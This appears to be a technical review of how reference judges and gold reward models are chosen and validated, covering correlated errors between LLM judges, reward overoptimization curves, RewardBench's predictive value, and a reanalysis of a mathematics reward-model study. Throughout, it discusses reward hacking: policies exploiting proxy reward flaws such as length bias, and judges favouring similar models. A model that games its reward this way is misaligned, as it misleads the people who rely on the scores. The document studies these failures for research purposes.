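All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since more accurate models also resemble good judges more. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was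 more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%). The effect also appears between unrelated models, so self-preference alone doesn't explain it. Goel and colleagues note that they have shown an association and not a cause.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tried to separate shared mistakes from hard questions, which all models tend to miss. They estimated how likely each of 18 models was to fail a question of a given difficulty, then measured how much more often two models failed together than expected from those estimates. They gave more weight to joint failures on easy questions. They also measured how often two failing models chose the same wrong option, adjusting for that option's popularity with other models.

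The team calculated both measures on 1,000 biology and psychology questions, then checked how trustworthy a judge's approval was on 1,000 law and business questions. Approval was less trustworthy for models that shared more mistakes with the judge, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 for the two measures. For judging on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the same measures gave correlations of 0.44 and 0.46. Testing on different subjects strengthens the result, because a quirk of particular questions cannot explain it.

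The audit also has weaknesses. It used only three judges, and its mathematics result for joint failures depends on how much weight easy questions get: the correlation was 0.44 with the chosen weighting, 0.03 with none, and 0.28 or less with any stronger weighting. A judge's approval is also less trustworthy for any weak model, because more of that model's answers are wrong, and simple rank correlations do not separate this effect from shared mistakes. The audit supports the result of Goel and colleagues but would not establish it alone.

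### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Three studies suggest that more accurate models tend to be more similar to each other. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same after accounting for shared developers and, where they knew it, shared architecture.

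Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges on 400 pairs of responses in which one response was known to be better. Three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92% accuracy, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open models averaged 66% accuracy, with a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between the leading models' errors and the small models' errors was only 0.07. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each pair left the correlation among the leading models almost unchanged.

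Choosing a judge from another developer seems to help only a little. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that the errors of 15 recent models on a mix of standard benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. Chen graded the answers with a program, so judge bias did not affect these figures.

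The main objection is that some of these apparent mistakes may be correct answers to questions with a wrong key. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faulty questions account for a larger share of the remaining errors, and good models will all be marked wrong on the same ones. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that in many cases, cleaning up older benchmarks removed more than half of the apparent errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that errors in MMLU-Pro's key have spread to later benchmarks, and Goel and colleagues relied partly on MMLU-Pro.

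A few wrong labels could make judges' errors look much more correlated than they are. Suppose the judges' real errors are independent, 5% of the labels are wrong, and each judge appears to be 92% accurate. Their apparent errors would then have a correlation of about 0.56, the same figure that Hossain and colleagues measured. With 3% wrong labels, it would be about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation. But they tested small judges with about 63% accuracy, whose real errors outnumber the false ones, so the test doesn't show how label noise affects the leading models.

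When every model gives the same answer and it contradicts the answer key, either the benchmark or the models may be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems on which every model on a panel gave the same answer and was marked wrong. Two were grading faults, where the models had the right answer in a different format. The other four were real shared mistakes. In one, all four models gave a heat of formation per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 8.9% of the questions in one image benchmark, every usable model answer was the same and contradicted the key. It treats these only as candidates for relabelling, because when its models failed together, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time.

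Forecasting avoids the problem of wrong answer keys, since events supply the answers. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is loose, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction and the human range comes from earlier research on other questions.

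The cause of the trend is also unclear. Goel and colleagues found it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, but when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further on human preferences, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly.

Even a weaker version of the trend matters for choosing a reference, because the most accurate candidate tends to be the one whose mistakes most resemble those of other strong models. Suppose a 92% accurate judge grades an equally accurate peer, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. By the agreement formula, the peer scores 93.5%, a perfect system scores 92%, and a new system with 95% accuracy and independent errors scores 88%. If the true correlation is only half as high, the peer scores 89%, still ahead of the more accurate new system.

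## Gold reward models: how they are picked and whether the picking metric predicts the job

In experiments with a gold reward model, researchers define the reference judge's scores as the truth, so they don't have to ask whether the judge is right. They then study what happens when a model trains against a smaller reward model that only approximates those scores. This works well for some questions about optimization, but less well when readers take the results as findings about human preferences, because the results then depend on how closely the gold model matches people.

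### The experiment that set the pattern

Later studies largely copy the setup of Gao and colleagues, who used a 6-billion-parameter gold model that OpenAI had already trained as the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The gold model labelled pairs of responses for the proxies, marking the higher-scoring response as preferred however small the difference. Gao and colleagues then optimized a starting model against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely.

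For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed the curve given earlier, R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was

R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. The curve's peak height is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the maximum gold score. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 responses per prompt. It falls back to its starting level at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million.

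The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues think it probably doesn't hold for very small amounts of optimization. They have better evidence for the best-of-n curve. They chose its formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of a new experiment with n up to 60,000.

Two problems shape these curves. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed. Then only a fraction Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) of a high scorer's lead is real, as in the winner's curse. This noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues see its effect in the gap between the proxy's slope and α.

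They attribute the eventual fall, and so most of β, to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much worse a proxy gets on unfamiliar responses, which they identified by checking for any token (a word or part of a word) that was very improbable given the proxy's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of pairs without such tokens and 58% of pairs with them.

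Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the optimized model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

### True by definition

This design is only partly circular. The gold model defines what counts as good in a simulation, and the experiment tests what happens there when developers optimize against an imperfect copy of what they care about. The result can be useful even if the gold model's scores are a poor measure of real quality.

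The trouble starts when someone reads the gold score as human preference. Let P, G and H be the scores that the proxy, the gold model and people give to a response. The proxy's error from a human point of view is

P − H = (P − G) + (G − H).

The experiment measures only P − G. The proxy tends to learn the gold model's errors, G − H, because it trains on the gold model's labels. Suppose the gold model adds 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, people don't care about length, and the proxy copies the gold model exactly. Training that makes answers 300 words longer will then raise both scores by 0.6 points without making people like the answers more, and the experiment will show no overoptimization.

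Gao and colleagues describe the gap between labels and human intent as their main limitation. Even human labels can have this gap, since labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted. Gao and colleagues also warn that results from the synthetic setting might not transfer to the real world because reward models are substantially correlated. Their gold model and proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture. A proxy can probably imitate a related model more easily than it can imitate people, in which case the experiment would underestimate overoptimization.

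Comparisons between training methods are safer than measurements of any one method, because the gold model's errors cancel out as long as they help both methods equally. This fails when one method benefits more from them, for example when one lets answers grow longer and the other holds their length constant.

Gold models are also more consistent than people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* notes that human annotators typically agree on only 60–75% of comparisons, and it imitates this by flipping 25% of the gold labels at random. The team trained five proxies on the same labels and combined their scores by taking either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Under best-of-n, both methods prevented overoptimization, with or without the flipped labels. They improved the final gold score over single proxies by up to about 30% with clean labels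 and 75% with flipped ones.

The flipped labels make the test harder, but they don't make the gold model more like a person. Random flips favour no particular kind of response, so a proxy with enough data can still learn the gold model's order of preference. A gold model's bias towards long answers is systematic, so a proxy learns it more thoroughly with more data. All five proxies in the ensemble learned from one gold model, so they will tend to share its errors, and a penalty for disagreement can't detect an error they all share.

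### The reasons researchers give for their choice

Later studies mostly justify their gold models by size, cost or precedent. The ensemble study used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. The paper calls the model "a reasonable choice" because it is much larger than the proxies and about as large as Gao and colleagues' gold model.

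Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) reused that model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means training a model against a reward model of human preferences. Wolf and colleagues cite the gold model's earlier use and describe the size difference as "justifying the use of the gold reward model as a proxy for human labellers". Dai and colleagues trained their own gold model and point to the high cost of human evaluation. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a public model, ArmoRM, which they call "a high-quality reward model".

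| Study | Gold model | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B, from InstructGPT | Cost of human labels |
| *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* | 7B, from AlpacaFarm | Much larger than the proxies |
| Wolf and colleagues | The same 7B model | Size difference and earlier use |
| Dai and colleagues | Their own 8B model | Cost of human evaluation |
| Razin and colleagues | ArmoRM, 8B | Quality |

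Choosing a gold model much larger than the proxy makes sense because the proxy then can't copy it perfectly, so the simulation keeps some of the difficulty of the real problem. But size affects only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. A 7-billion-parameter model can be far too complex for a small proxy to copy and still rate answers differently than people do.

Reusing a gold model because earlier papers used it makes studies easier to compare but makes their results less independent. If several papers test their remedies on the same gold model, they may all benefit from the same quirk in it. Razin and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their experiments with a different gold model, and they got similar results. This check needs no human labels, but it can't reveal errors that both gold models share.

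A gold model trained on a public dataset can also learn from another model's ratings instead of people's. Dai and colleagues trained theirs on 57,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4, so its scores imitate GPT-4's ratings.

Wolf and colleagues' results show how easily a reader can mistake findings from a simulation for findings about the real world. They studied iterated RLHF, in which developers collect new labels on the latest model's responses, retrain the proxy and optimize again. Gao and colleagues had predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k, so the second round would add 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

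Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and also found diminishing returns, with most methods improving little after the third. The comparison with the formula is loose because the formula assumes that distances add up across rounds, while their most reliable method restarted from the original model each round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds, and training each proxy on all the labels collected so far gave the best results.

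Proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters became better at predicting one 7-billion-parameter model, though the paper's abstract describes them as increasingly approximating "ground-truth preferences". Each round of new gold labels can shrink P − G but does not change G − H. Collecting each round's labels from real people might also narrow G − H, since people could object to whatever the latest model had learned to exploit.

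Some studies do not rely on the gold model alone. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that models give more consistent verdicts than people, and add an experiment in which an LLM emulates human behaviour. This tests whether the method depends on one kind of stand-in for people, though both kinds are models.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* uses human judges to check whether the gains from a new reward model are real "rather than merely better agreement with another reward model". Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from a model before and after training with the new reward model. On average, they preferred the trained model on 51% of pairs and the original on 31%, and called the rest ties. On a larger set, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model on 50% of pairs and the original on 22%.

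The human result is in the same direction as the machine result, but it is imprecise. With only 50 pairs, the 20-point lead has a standard error of roughly 9 to 12 points. The two experts also differed, with one preferring the original model on 42% of pairs and the other on 20%. Still, even a test this small provides information about G − H, which gold scores can't provide, however many there are.

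### Do size and leaderboard rank predict human votes?

Researchers could instead choose the reward model that ranks highest on a leaderboard. The best-known leaderboard has been RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, safety and reasoning.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores predict what people think of models trained with a given reward model. They selected nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Each scored 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and one of the other 15 became the rejected one. The team then trained one copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimization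 (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of responses. The training was otherwise identical.

The team put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and collected 12,190 votes. Among these top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the trained models' Arena scores.

Five of the nine reward models also appear in a table of RewardBench scores in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, which makes the pattern easy to see:

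| Reward model | RewardBench score | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 1172 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | 1189 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 1173 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.4 | 1200 |

The correlation for these five is −0.65. The Llama model scored 1178 before this training, so the reward model with the highest RewardBench score in the table produced no improvement that voters could detect. Scores across all nine ranged from 1172 to 1216, and four were slightly below the untrained model's, though within the margin of error. The best score, from Athene-RM-70B, corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the untrained model.

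Larger models did not reliably score higher either. Nemotron, by far the largest reward model at 340 billion parameters, finished last. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter version scored 1204, well above the 20-billion-parameter version's 1173. Athene's larger version beat its smaller one by only 7 points, which could be chance.

The negative correlation could easily be luck, since it comes from only nine models, so it doesn't mean that a high RewardBench score is a bad sign in general. The team had also chosen only high scorers, and correlations tend to weaken when the candidates differ little on the metric. That doesn't normally reverse a correlation, however, so there may be another cause, such as developers tuning their models to the benchmark. *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor from 2025, provides a possible sign of this: its scores matched scores on the original less well for other developers'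 reward models than for the team's own.

Frick and colleagues tested 12 metrics in 12 subject areas to find better predictors. Of these metrics, agreement with individual human votes correlated most strongly with the Arena results, at 0.77. Looking at a reward model's accuracy in its weaker subject areas raised the correlation slightly, to 0.80. The researchers suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

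Those figures are probably too high, because the winner's curse applies to metrics as well as judges. With nine reward models, the best of 20 independent metrics with no predictive value would reach a correlation of about 0.6 by luck. The real metrics overlap, which reduces the inflation, but testing the winning metric on new reward models would give a fairer estimate. Frick and colleagues also caution that they used only one base model and that DPO may exploit a reward model's flaws less than reinforcement learning does.

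The same data give a rough idea of how far gold models' judgments are from people's. Athene-RM-70B, the reward model behind the best Arena result, agreed with human voters on about 67% of pairs without ties. That figure understates its quality because some of the disagreement reflects differences between voters, but calling a model "gold" can still hide a lot of uncertainty about its judgments.

### Good for best-of-n, less informative for training

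*RewardBench 2* uses 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. In most subject areas, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

*RewardBench 2* compares reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in two practical uses. In the best-of-n test, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to questions from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. Average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with average performance on this test. The two tasks are very similar, since *RewardBench 2* requires finding a good response among four and best-of-n requires finding one among 16. Most of the seven benchmarks also have an oracle, so their results don't depend on another model's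 judgments.

The second test used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. The benchmark helped identify poor reward models but not choose among decent ones. Those with benchmark accuracies from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of about the same quality. The team reported only the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which may have hidden some differences. A reward model that briefly improves a policy and then ruins it looks good if the best checkpoint comes from before the decline.

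Some high-scoring reward models did badly. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or when it had been trained on different kinds of prompts. The team found the same limitation with other benchmarks. It therefore recommends applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading that reward model.

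The selection metric is also slightly circular itself. For the 475 factuality questions, two LLMs labelled the responses as accurate or inaccurate, and the team kept only the labels on which both agreed. People spot-checked these labels. Requiring agreement removes many mistakes made by only one LLM, but mistakes that both make can remain in the answer key.

### A perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

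Razin and colleagues proved that accuracy can fail as a selection metric even if researchers measure it without error. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because it learns from score differences among the responses the policy writes.

Suppose a policy writes excellent answers half the time, ordinary ones half the time, and dreadful ones almost never. Reward model A scores these 0.02, 0 and −1, so it ranks them all correctly. Reward model B scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, wrongly placing dreadful answers above ordinary ones, but this mistake hardly matters while dreadful answers remain rare. Training with B will at first shift the policy from ordinary to excellent answers 50 times as fast, because B separates them by 1 point and A by only 0.02.

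Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the rewards that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of ten.

They then proved that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which the policy improves arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one with which it improves quickly. This second proof treats the policy as a table with a separate adjustable number for each response, and both proofs assume exact calculations that real training can only approximate. Their third result is that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy, because a reward model may give distinct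 scores to one policy's typical responses but not to another's.

Their experiments agreed with the theory. Using ArmoRM's scores as the truth, they trained five ordinary proxies that ranked 59–66% of the starting policy's response pairs correctly. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The perfect model raised the true score more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to including the artificial perfect model, and Razin and colleagues say that accuracy isn't always a bad sign.

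For the first couple of passes, training on some proxies raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, gains from the proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer training goes on, and a short experiment can favour a reward model that will later do harm.

Best-of-n is an exception because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. This helps explain why *RewardBench 2* predicted best-of-n results much better than PPO results.

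But reward variance cannot explain Frick and colleagues' findings. They chose training pairs using only the reward models' rankings, so the distances between scores had no effect. Distances also have no effect when a gold model only labels pairs for a proxy, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. For labeling, agreement with people matters more than reward variance. Distances do matter when the gold model scores the finished policy, because a few extreme scores can move the average.

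### Copy the job or measure something else

Selecting a gold model by its performance on the job it will later do makes certification circular. Kim, Kang and colleagues, for instance, chose their gold model by its performance under best-of-64 sampling. A model selected partly because of its biases can then reward the same biases in whatever it is used to certify. Using a different metric reduces the circularity but may pick the wrong model, as RewardBench apparently did among the top candidates in the Arena experiment.

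Using a different metric lowers the chosen model's expected performance on the job by an amount that depends on ρ, the metric's correlation with that performance. Under the normal model used earlier for judges, the top scorer from K candidates performs on average ρκ_K standard deviations above the mean on the job. With ten candidates, selecting by a perfect metric gains 1.54 standard deviations and selecting by one with ρ = 0.87 gains 1.34, so an imperfect metric can be nearly as good. At ρ = 0, the choice is no better than a random draw, and at a negative ρ it is worse.

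Even if the correlation is high across all reward models, the metric may also be a poor predictor among the best ones. The 0.87 correlation comes from 113 reward models with a wide range of scores. If a team's shortlist varied only a quarter as much on the metric, the correlation within it would fall to about 0.40, and the gain from using the metric to choose among ten models would be 0.6 standard deviations.

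Researchers can estimate ρ only by having several candidates do the job and checking the results against something outside the pool of models. *RewardBench 2* did this for 113 reward models, which was possible because most of its best-of-n tasks had known answers. Frick and colleagues needed thousands of human votes to check nine. Gold models are most useful for qualities without an answer key, where the check is expensive and researchers are most tempted to skip it.

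## A reward-model study that chose its reference by best-of-64 accuracy

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can check a gold model against them and find out how much a circular choice distorted the results. Kim and colleagues provide the data for such a check. They compared 14 reward models on mathematics, used the one with the highest best-of-64 accuracy as the gold model, and measured how far the other 13 fell short of it. They then repeated the measurements with correct answers in place of the gold model.

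### The models and the choice

Nine of the 14 reward models give each response a single score. The other five, called process reward models (PRMs), score each step of a solution. Kim and colleagues combined the step scores with a geometric mean so that a solution doesn't lose points just for having more steps. Two policies, the mathematics specialist MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the general-purpose Llama3-8B-Instruct, wrote solutions to the 500 high-school problems in the MATH500 test set.

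The gold model was Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen2.5-7B (the Skywork PRM). It chose a correct answer from 64 MetaMATH solutions to each problem 56.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the next best model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (the Qwen PRM). The gold model was used only for measurement. The other reward models came ready-made from various developers and, unlike the proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiment, were not trained on the gold model's labels.

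Chance had little effect on the choice. The 14 scores have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, and the noise on 500 problems is about 2.2 points, so the Skywork PRM's score is probably no more than a point too high by the winner's-curse formula. The Skywork PRM also beat the Qwen PRM by 28.2% to 22.3% on Gaokao-math, a set of 390 questions translated from the Chinese college entrance exam.

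### The degree of overoptimization

Kim and colleagues summarize each reward model's performance in one number, the degree of overoptimization:

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx.

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence, and f and g are the curves of gold scores when the best of n responses is picked by the gold model and by another reward model, respectively. Both curves have the form x(α − βx), so the area under each is αk²/2 − βk³/3, where k is the largest value of x. The largest n was 1,024, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5.93 nats, so k is about 2.44. Measuring γ for one reward model takes more than 500,000 scored responses.

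The gold model always picks the response with the highest gold score, so no other model's pick can score higher. Apart from small errors in the fit, g therefore never rises above f, and the formula reduces to

γ = 1 − (area under g)/(area under f).

A γ of 0.3 means a reward model achieves 70% of the gold model's gain over the whole range. A γ of 1 means no gain, and a γ above 1 means net harm.

The name is slightly misleading, because γ also counts slow improvement. Suppose the gold curve is a straight line. One proxy gains half as much as the gold model at every point and never declines. Another initially gains as fast as the gold model, peaks two-thirds of the way along, and then loses a quarter of its gain. Both have a γ of 0.5, but only the second shows overoptimization in the usual sense.

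### The gold model against the answer key

The gold model's own γ is 0 by definition. To get a γ that doesn't depend on the gold model, Kim and colleagues replaced the gold score with an oracle, the correctness of the chosen response's answer. The reference curve is then presumably that of a perfect selector, which picks a correct response whenever the n responses include one.

| | Skywork PRM (gold) | Qwen PRM |
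|---|---|---|
| γ against the gold model, MetaMATH | 0 | 0.307 |
| γ against the oracle, MetaMATH | 0.416 | 0.457 |
| γ against the oracle, Llama3 | 0.435 | 0.349 |
| Best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500, MetaMATH | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| Best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500, Llama3 | 55.0% | 52.8% |
| Accuracy on MATH500 after PPO, MetaMATH | 29.4% | 30.2% |

On MetaMATH, the Skywork PRM achieves only about 58% of a perfect selector's gain. The Qwen PRM achieves 54%, or 93% of the Skywork PRM's gain. Measured by the gold scores, that figure is only 69%, which makes the Qwen PRM look much further behind than it is. The other 12 reward models also look further behind the Skywork PRM on its own scale than on the oracle's.

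After reinforcement learning with PPO, the Qwen PRM leads by 0.8 points, which is four problems out of 500 and could easily be chance. The Skywork PRM, chosen because it was clearly the best under best-of-64, is only level with several others after PPO. It tied with internlm2-7b-reward, which was ten points behind it under best-of-64. Kim and colleagues did not run PPO with process reward models on Llama3, because its output was hard to divide reliably into steps.

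### The ranking survived

Although the gold-based values of γ are wrong, they put the other 13 reward models in almost the right order. On MetaMATH, their rank correlation with the oracle-based values is 0.98. When the oracle replaces the gold model, Math-Shepherd, a process reward model, falls from fourth to sixth, swapping places with a model that scores whole responses. The other 11 models keep the same rank.

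That one change is in the direction we would expect from shared errors, since the gold model is also a process reward model. ReasonEval, another process reward model, and ArmoRM, which scores whole responses, have nearly the same γ against the oracle (0.772 and 0.782), but ReasonEval does better against the gold model (0.668, compared with 0.720 for ArmoRM). These differences are small and involve only a few models, so they are only weak evidence of favouritism.

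Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to find a benchmark that predicts γ and takes little compute to run. They tried 16 designs, each of which tests whether a reward model scores correct solutions above incorrect ones. The designs differ in who wrote the solutions, how many the model must compare, and how the comparisons count toward the score. For each design, they calculated r², the share of the variation in γ that a straight-line fit to the benchmark scores explains.

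| Benchmark design (MetaMATH) | r² with gold-based γ | r² with oracle-based γ |
|---|---|---|
| Human solution against one from an unaligned GPT-4, as in RewardBench | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| Rewritten human solution against one wrong solution from a random model | 0.720 | 0.820 |
| The same against nine wrong solutions, all of which it must beat | 0.870 | 0.936 |
| Three right against three wrong, all from random models | 0.877 | 0.943 |

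The RewardBench design does badly partly because its correct solutions are much shorter than its wrong ones. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for machine-written versions, so a reward model's score on this benchmark can depend on whether it favors shorter or longer solutions. Designs that draw solutions from many models and require several comparisons do much better.

All 16 designs have a lower r² with the gold-based γ than with the oracle-based one, by 0.06 on average, so the circular choice made the benchmarks look worse than they are. It barely changed their order. Twelve designs keep the same rank, and the other four are two pairs of neighbours that swap places. Dropping the gold model from the calculation doesn't reverse the result. The best design then has an r² of 0.85 with the gold-based γ and 0.92 with the oracle-based one.

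The benchmarks took their labels from the answer key, so the gold model's mistakes affected γ but not the benchmark scores. They therefore acted as noise and weakened the correlation. If the gold model had also labeled the benchmark solutions, its mistakes would have affected both γ and the benchmark scores, and could have made the correlation too high.

### How much the validation proves

Kim and colleagues also had to show that γ is worth predicting. Part of their evidence is that it tracks best-of-64 accuracy, which they had also used to select the gold model. Since the model with the highest accuracy is the gold model, its gold-based γ is automatically 0, the best possible value, so one of the 14 points in that comparison is guaranteed to fit.

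Using the oracle removes that problem, but γ still overlaps with the accuracy it is compared against. The paper's tables give an r² of 0.99 on MetaMATH between the oracle-based γ and best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500. Such a high value is almost inevitable, because γ measures the area around a curve of accuracy against n, and best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems is essentially one point on that curve. Gaokao-math is a better test because it uses different questions, and r² there is 0.89.

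PPO is an even better test because it is a different way of optimizing. Across the ten reward models the team tested on MetaMATH, the oracle-based γ has an r² of 0.75 with accuracy after PPO, and the gold-based γ has an r² of 0.61. Nearly all of the difference comes from the gold model's own gold-based γ, which is zero. Without that model, the r² values are 0.79 and 0.77. A team that had to rely on a gold model could therefore reduce the distortion by leaving that model out of any comparison that uses it as the reference.

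Kim and colleagues warn against treating γ as the goal. Some of the designs that best predict γ are worse at predicting PPO results: one has an r² of almost 0.9 for γ but 0.74 for PPO, while another design reaches more than 0.83 for PPO. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. More specifically, they suggest that these designs require a perfect ordering of the responses, while PPO benefits more from a steady signal across all of them. This explanation fits Razin and colleagues' results on reward variance, but with only ten models, the gap between 0.74 and 0.83 could be due to chance.

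### The Llama3 figures add no independent check

On Llama3, the gold-based and oracle-based values are in almost exactly the same order, but they agree too closely to be a convincing second confirmation. For 12 of the 13 other reward models, the oracle-based γ is between 1.763 and 1.765 times the gold-based γ. The exception, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, has a ratio of 1.72. On MetaMATH, the ratio varies from 1.00 to 1.49.

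Two separate measurements would almost never be proportional to three digits. Both columns may have come from the same curves, divided by two different reference areas. Whatever the cause, the match between the columns doesn't show whether the gold model agrees with the answer key on Llama3.

This also casts doubt on the most striking entry in the first table, where the Qwen PRM has a better γ against the oracle (0.349) than the gold model, the Skywork PRM (0.435). The Skywork PRM has the higher best-of-64 accuracy on Llama3, and the pattern across the other 13 models suggests that a model with its accuracy should have a γ of about 0.3. For the design that averages all nine pairings of three right and three wrong solutions, the paper reports an r² of 0.711 with the oracle-based γ. Recalculating r² from the paper's tables gives 0.71 if the gold model's γ is entered as 0, but 0.81 if it is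 entered as 0.435. The two models' γ values are therefore probably on different scales, and comparing them gives only weak evidence that the Qwen PRM is better.

### A different metric would have chosen a different reference

Best-of-64 accuracy was a sensible selection metric for a study of best-of-n, but the choice of gold model depends heavily on it. Across the 16 benchmark designs, the Skywork PRM comes first on six and the Qwen PRM on four. The Qwen PRM and internlm2-7b-reward tie for first on another, and four other models win the remaining five. The RewardBench design would have selected ArmoRM, whose best-of-64 accuracy on MetaMATH is 37.8%. A design that pairs human solutions with wrong ones from Gemma2-27B would have selected a small OpenAssistant model at 26.2%, the lowest accuracy of all 14 models.

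The date of the choice matters too. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) had already proposed testing one correct solution against nine wrong ones. The top model in that paper was internlm2-7b-reward. In the 2025 study's version of the test, internlm2-7b-reward scored 37.3%, compared with 55.1% for the Skywork PRM and 59.4% for the Qwen PRM.

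Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who developed the Qwen PRM, reached a different verdict on the two leading models in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They tested both on best-of-8 sampling across seven mathematics benchmarks, with solutions from a Qwen policy. The Qwen PRM's choices were right 67.6% of the time and the Skywork PRM's 64.8%, below the 66.2% from taking the most common of the eight answers. The Qwen PRM also scored higher at finding the first wrong step in a solution, with 73.5 out of 100 to the Skywork PRM's 42.1.

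The Qwen team had a stake in the result, and its tests differed from those of Kim and colleagues in several ways. For example, it multiplied the step scores instead of taking their geometric mean, which may favor some models. But the gap in finding wrong steps is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

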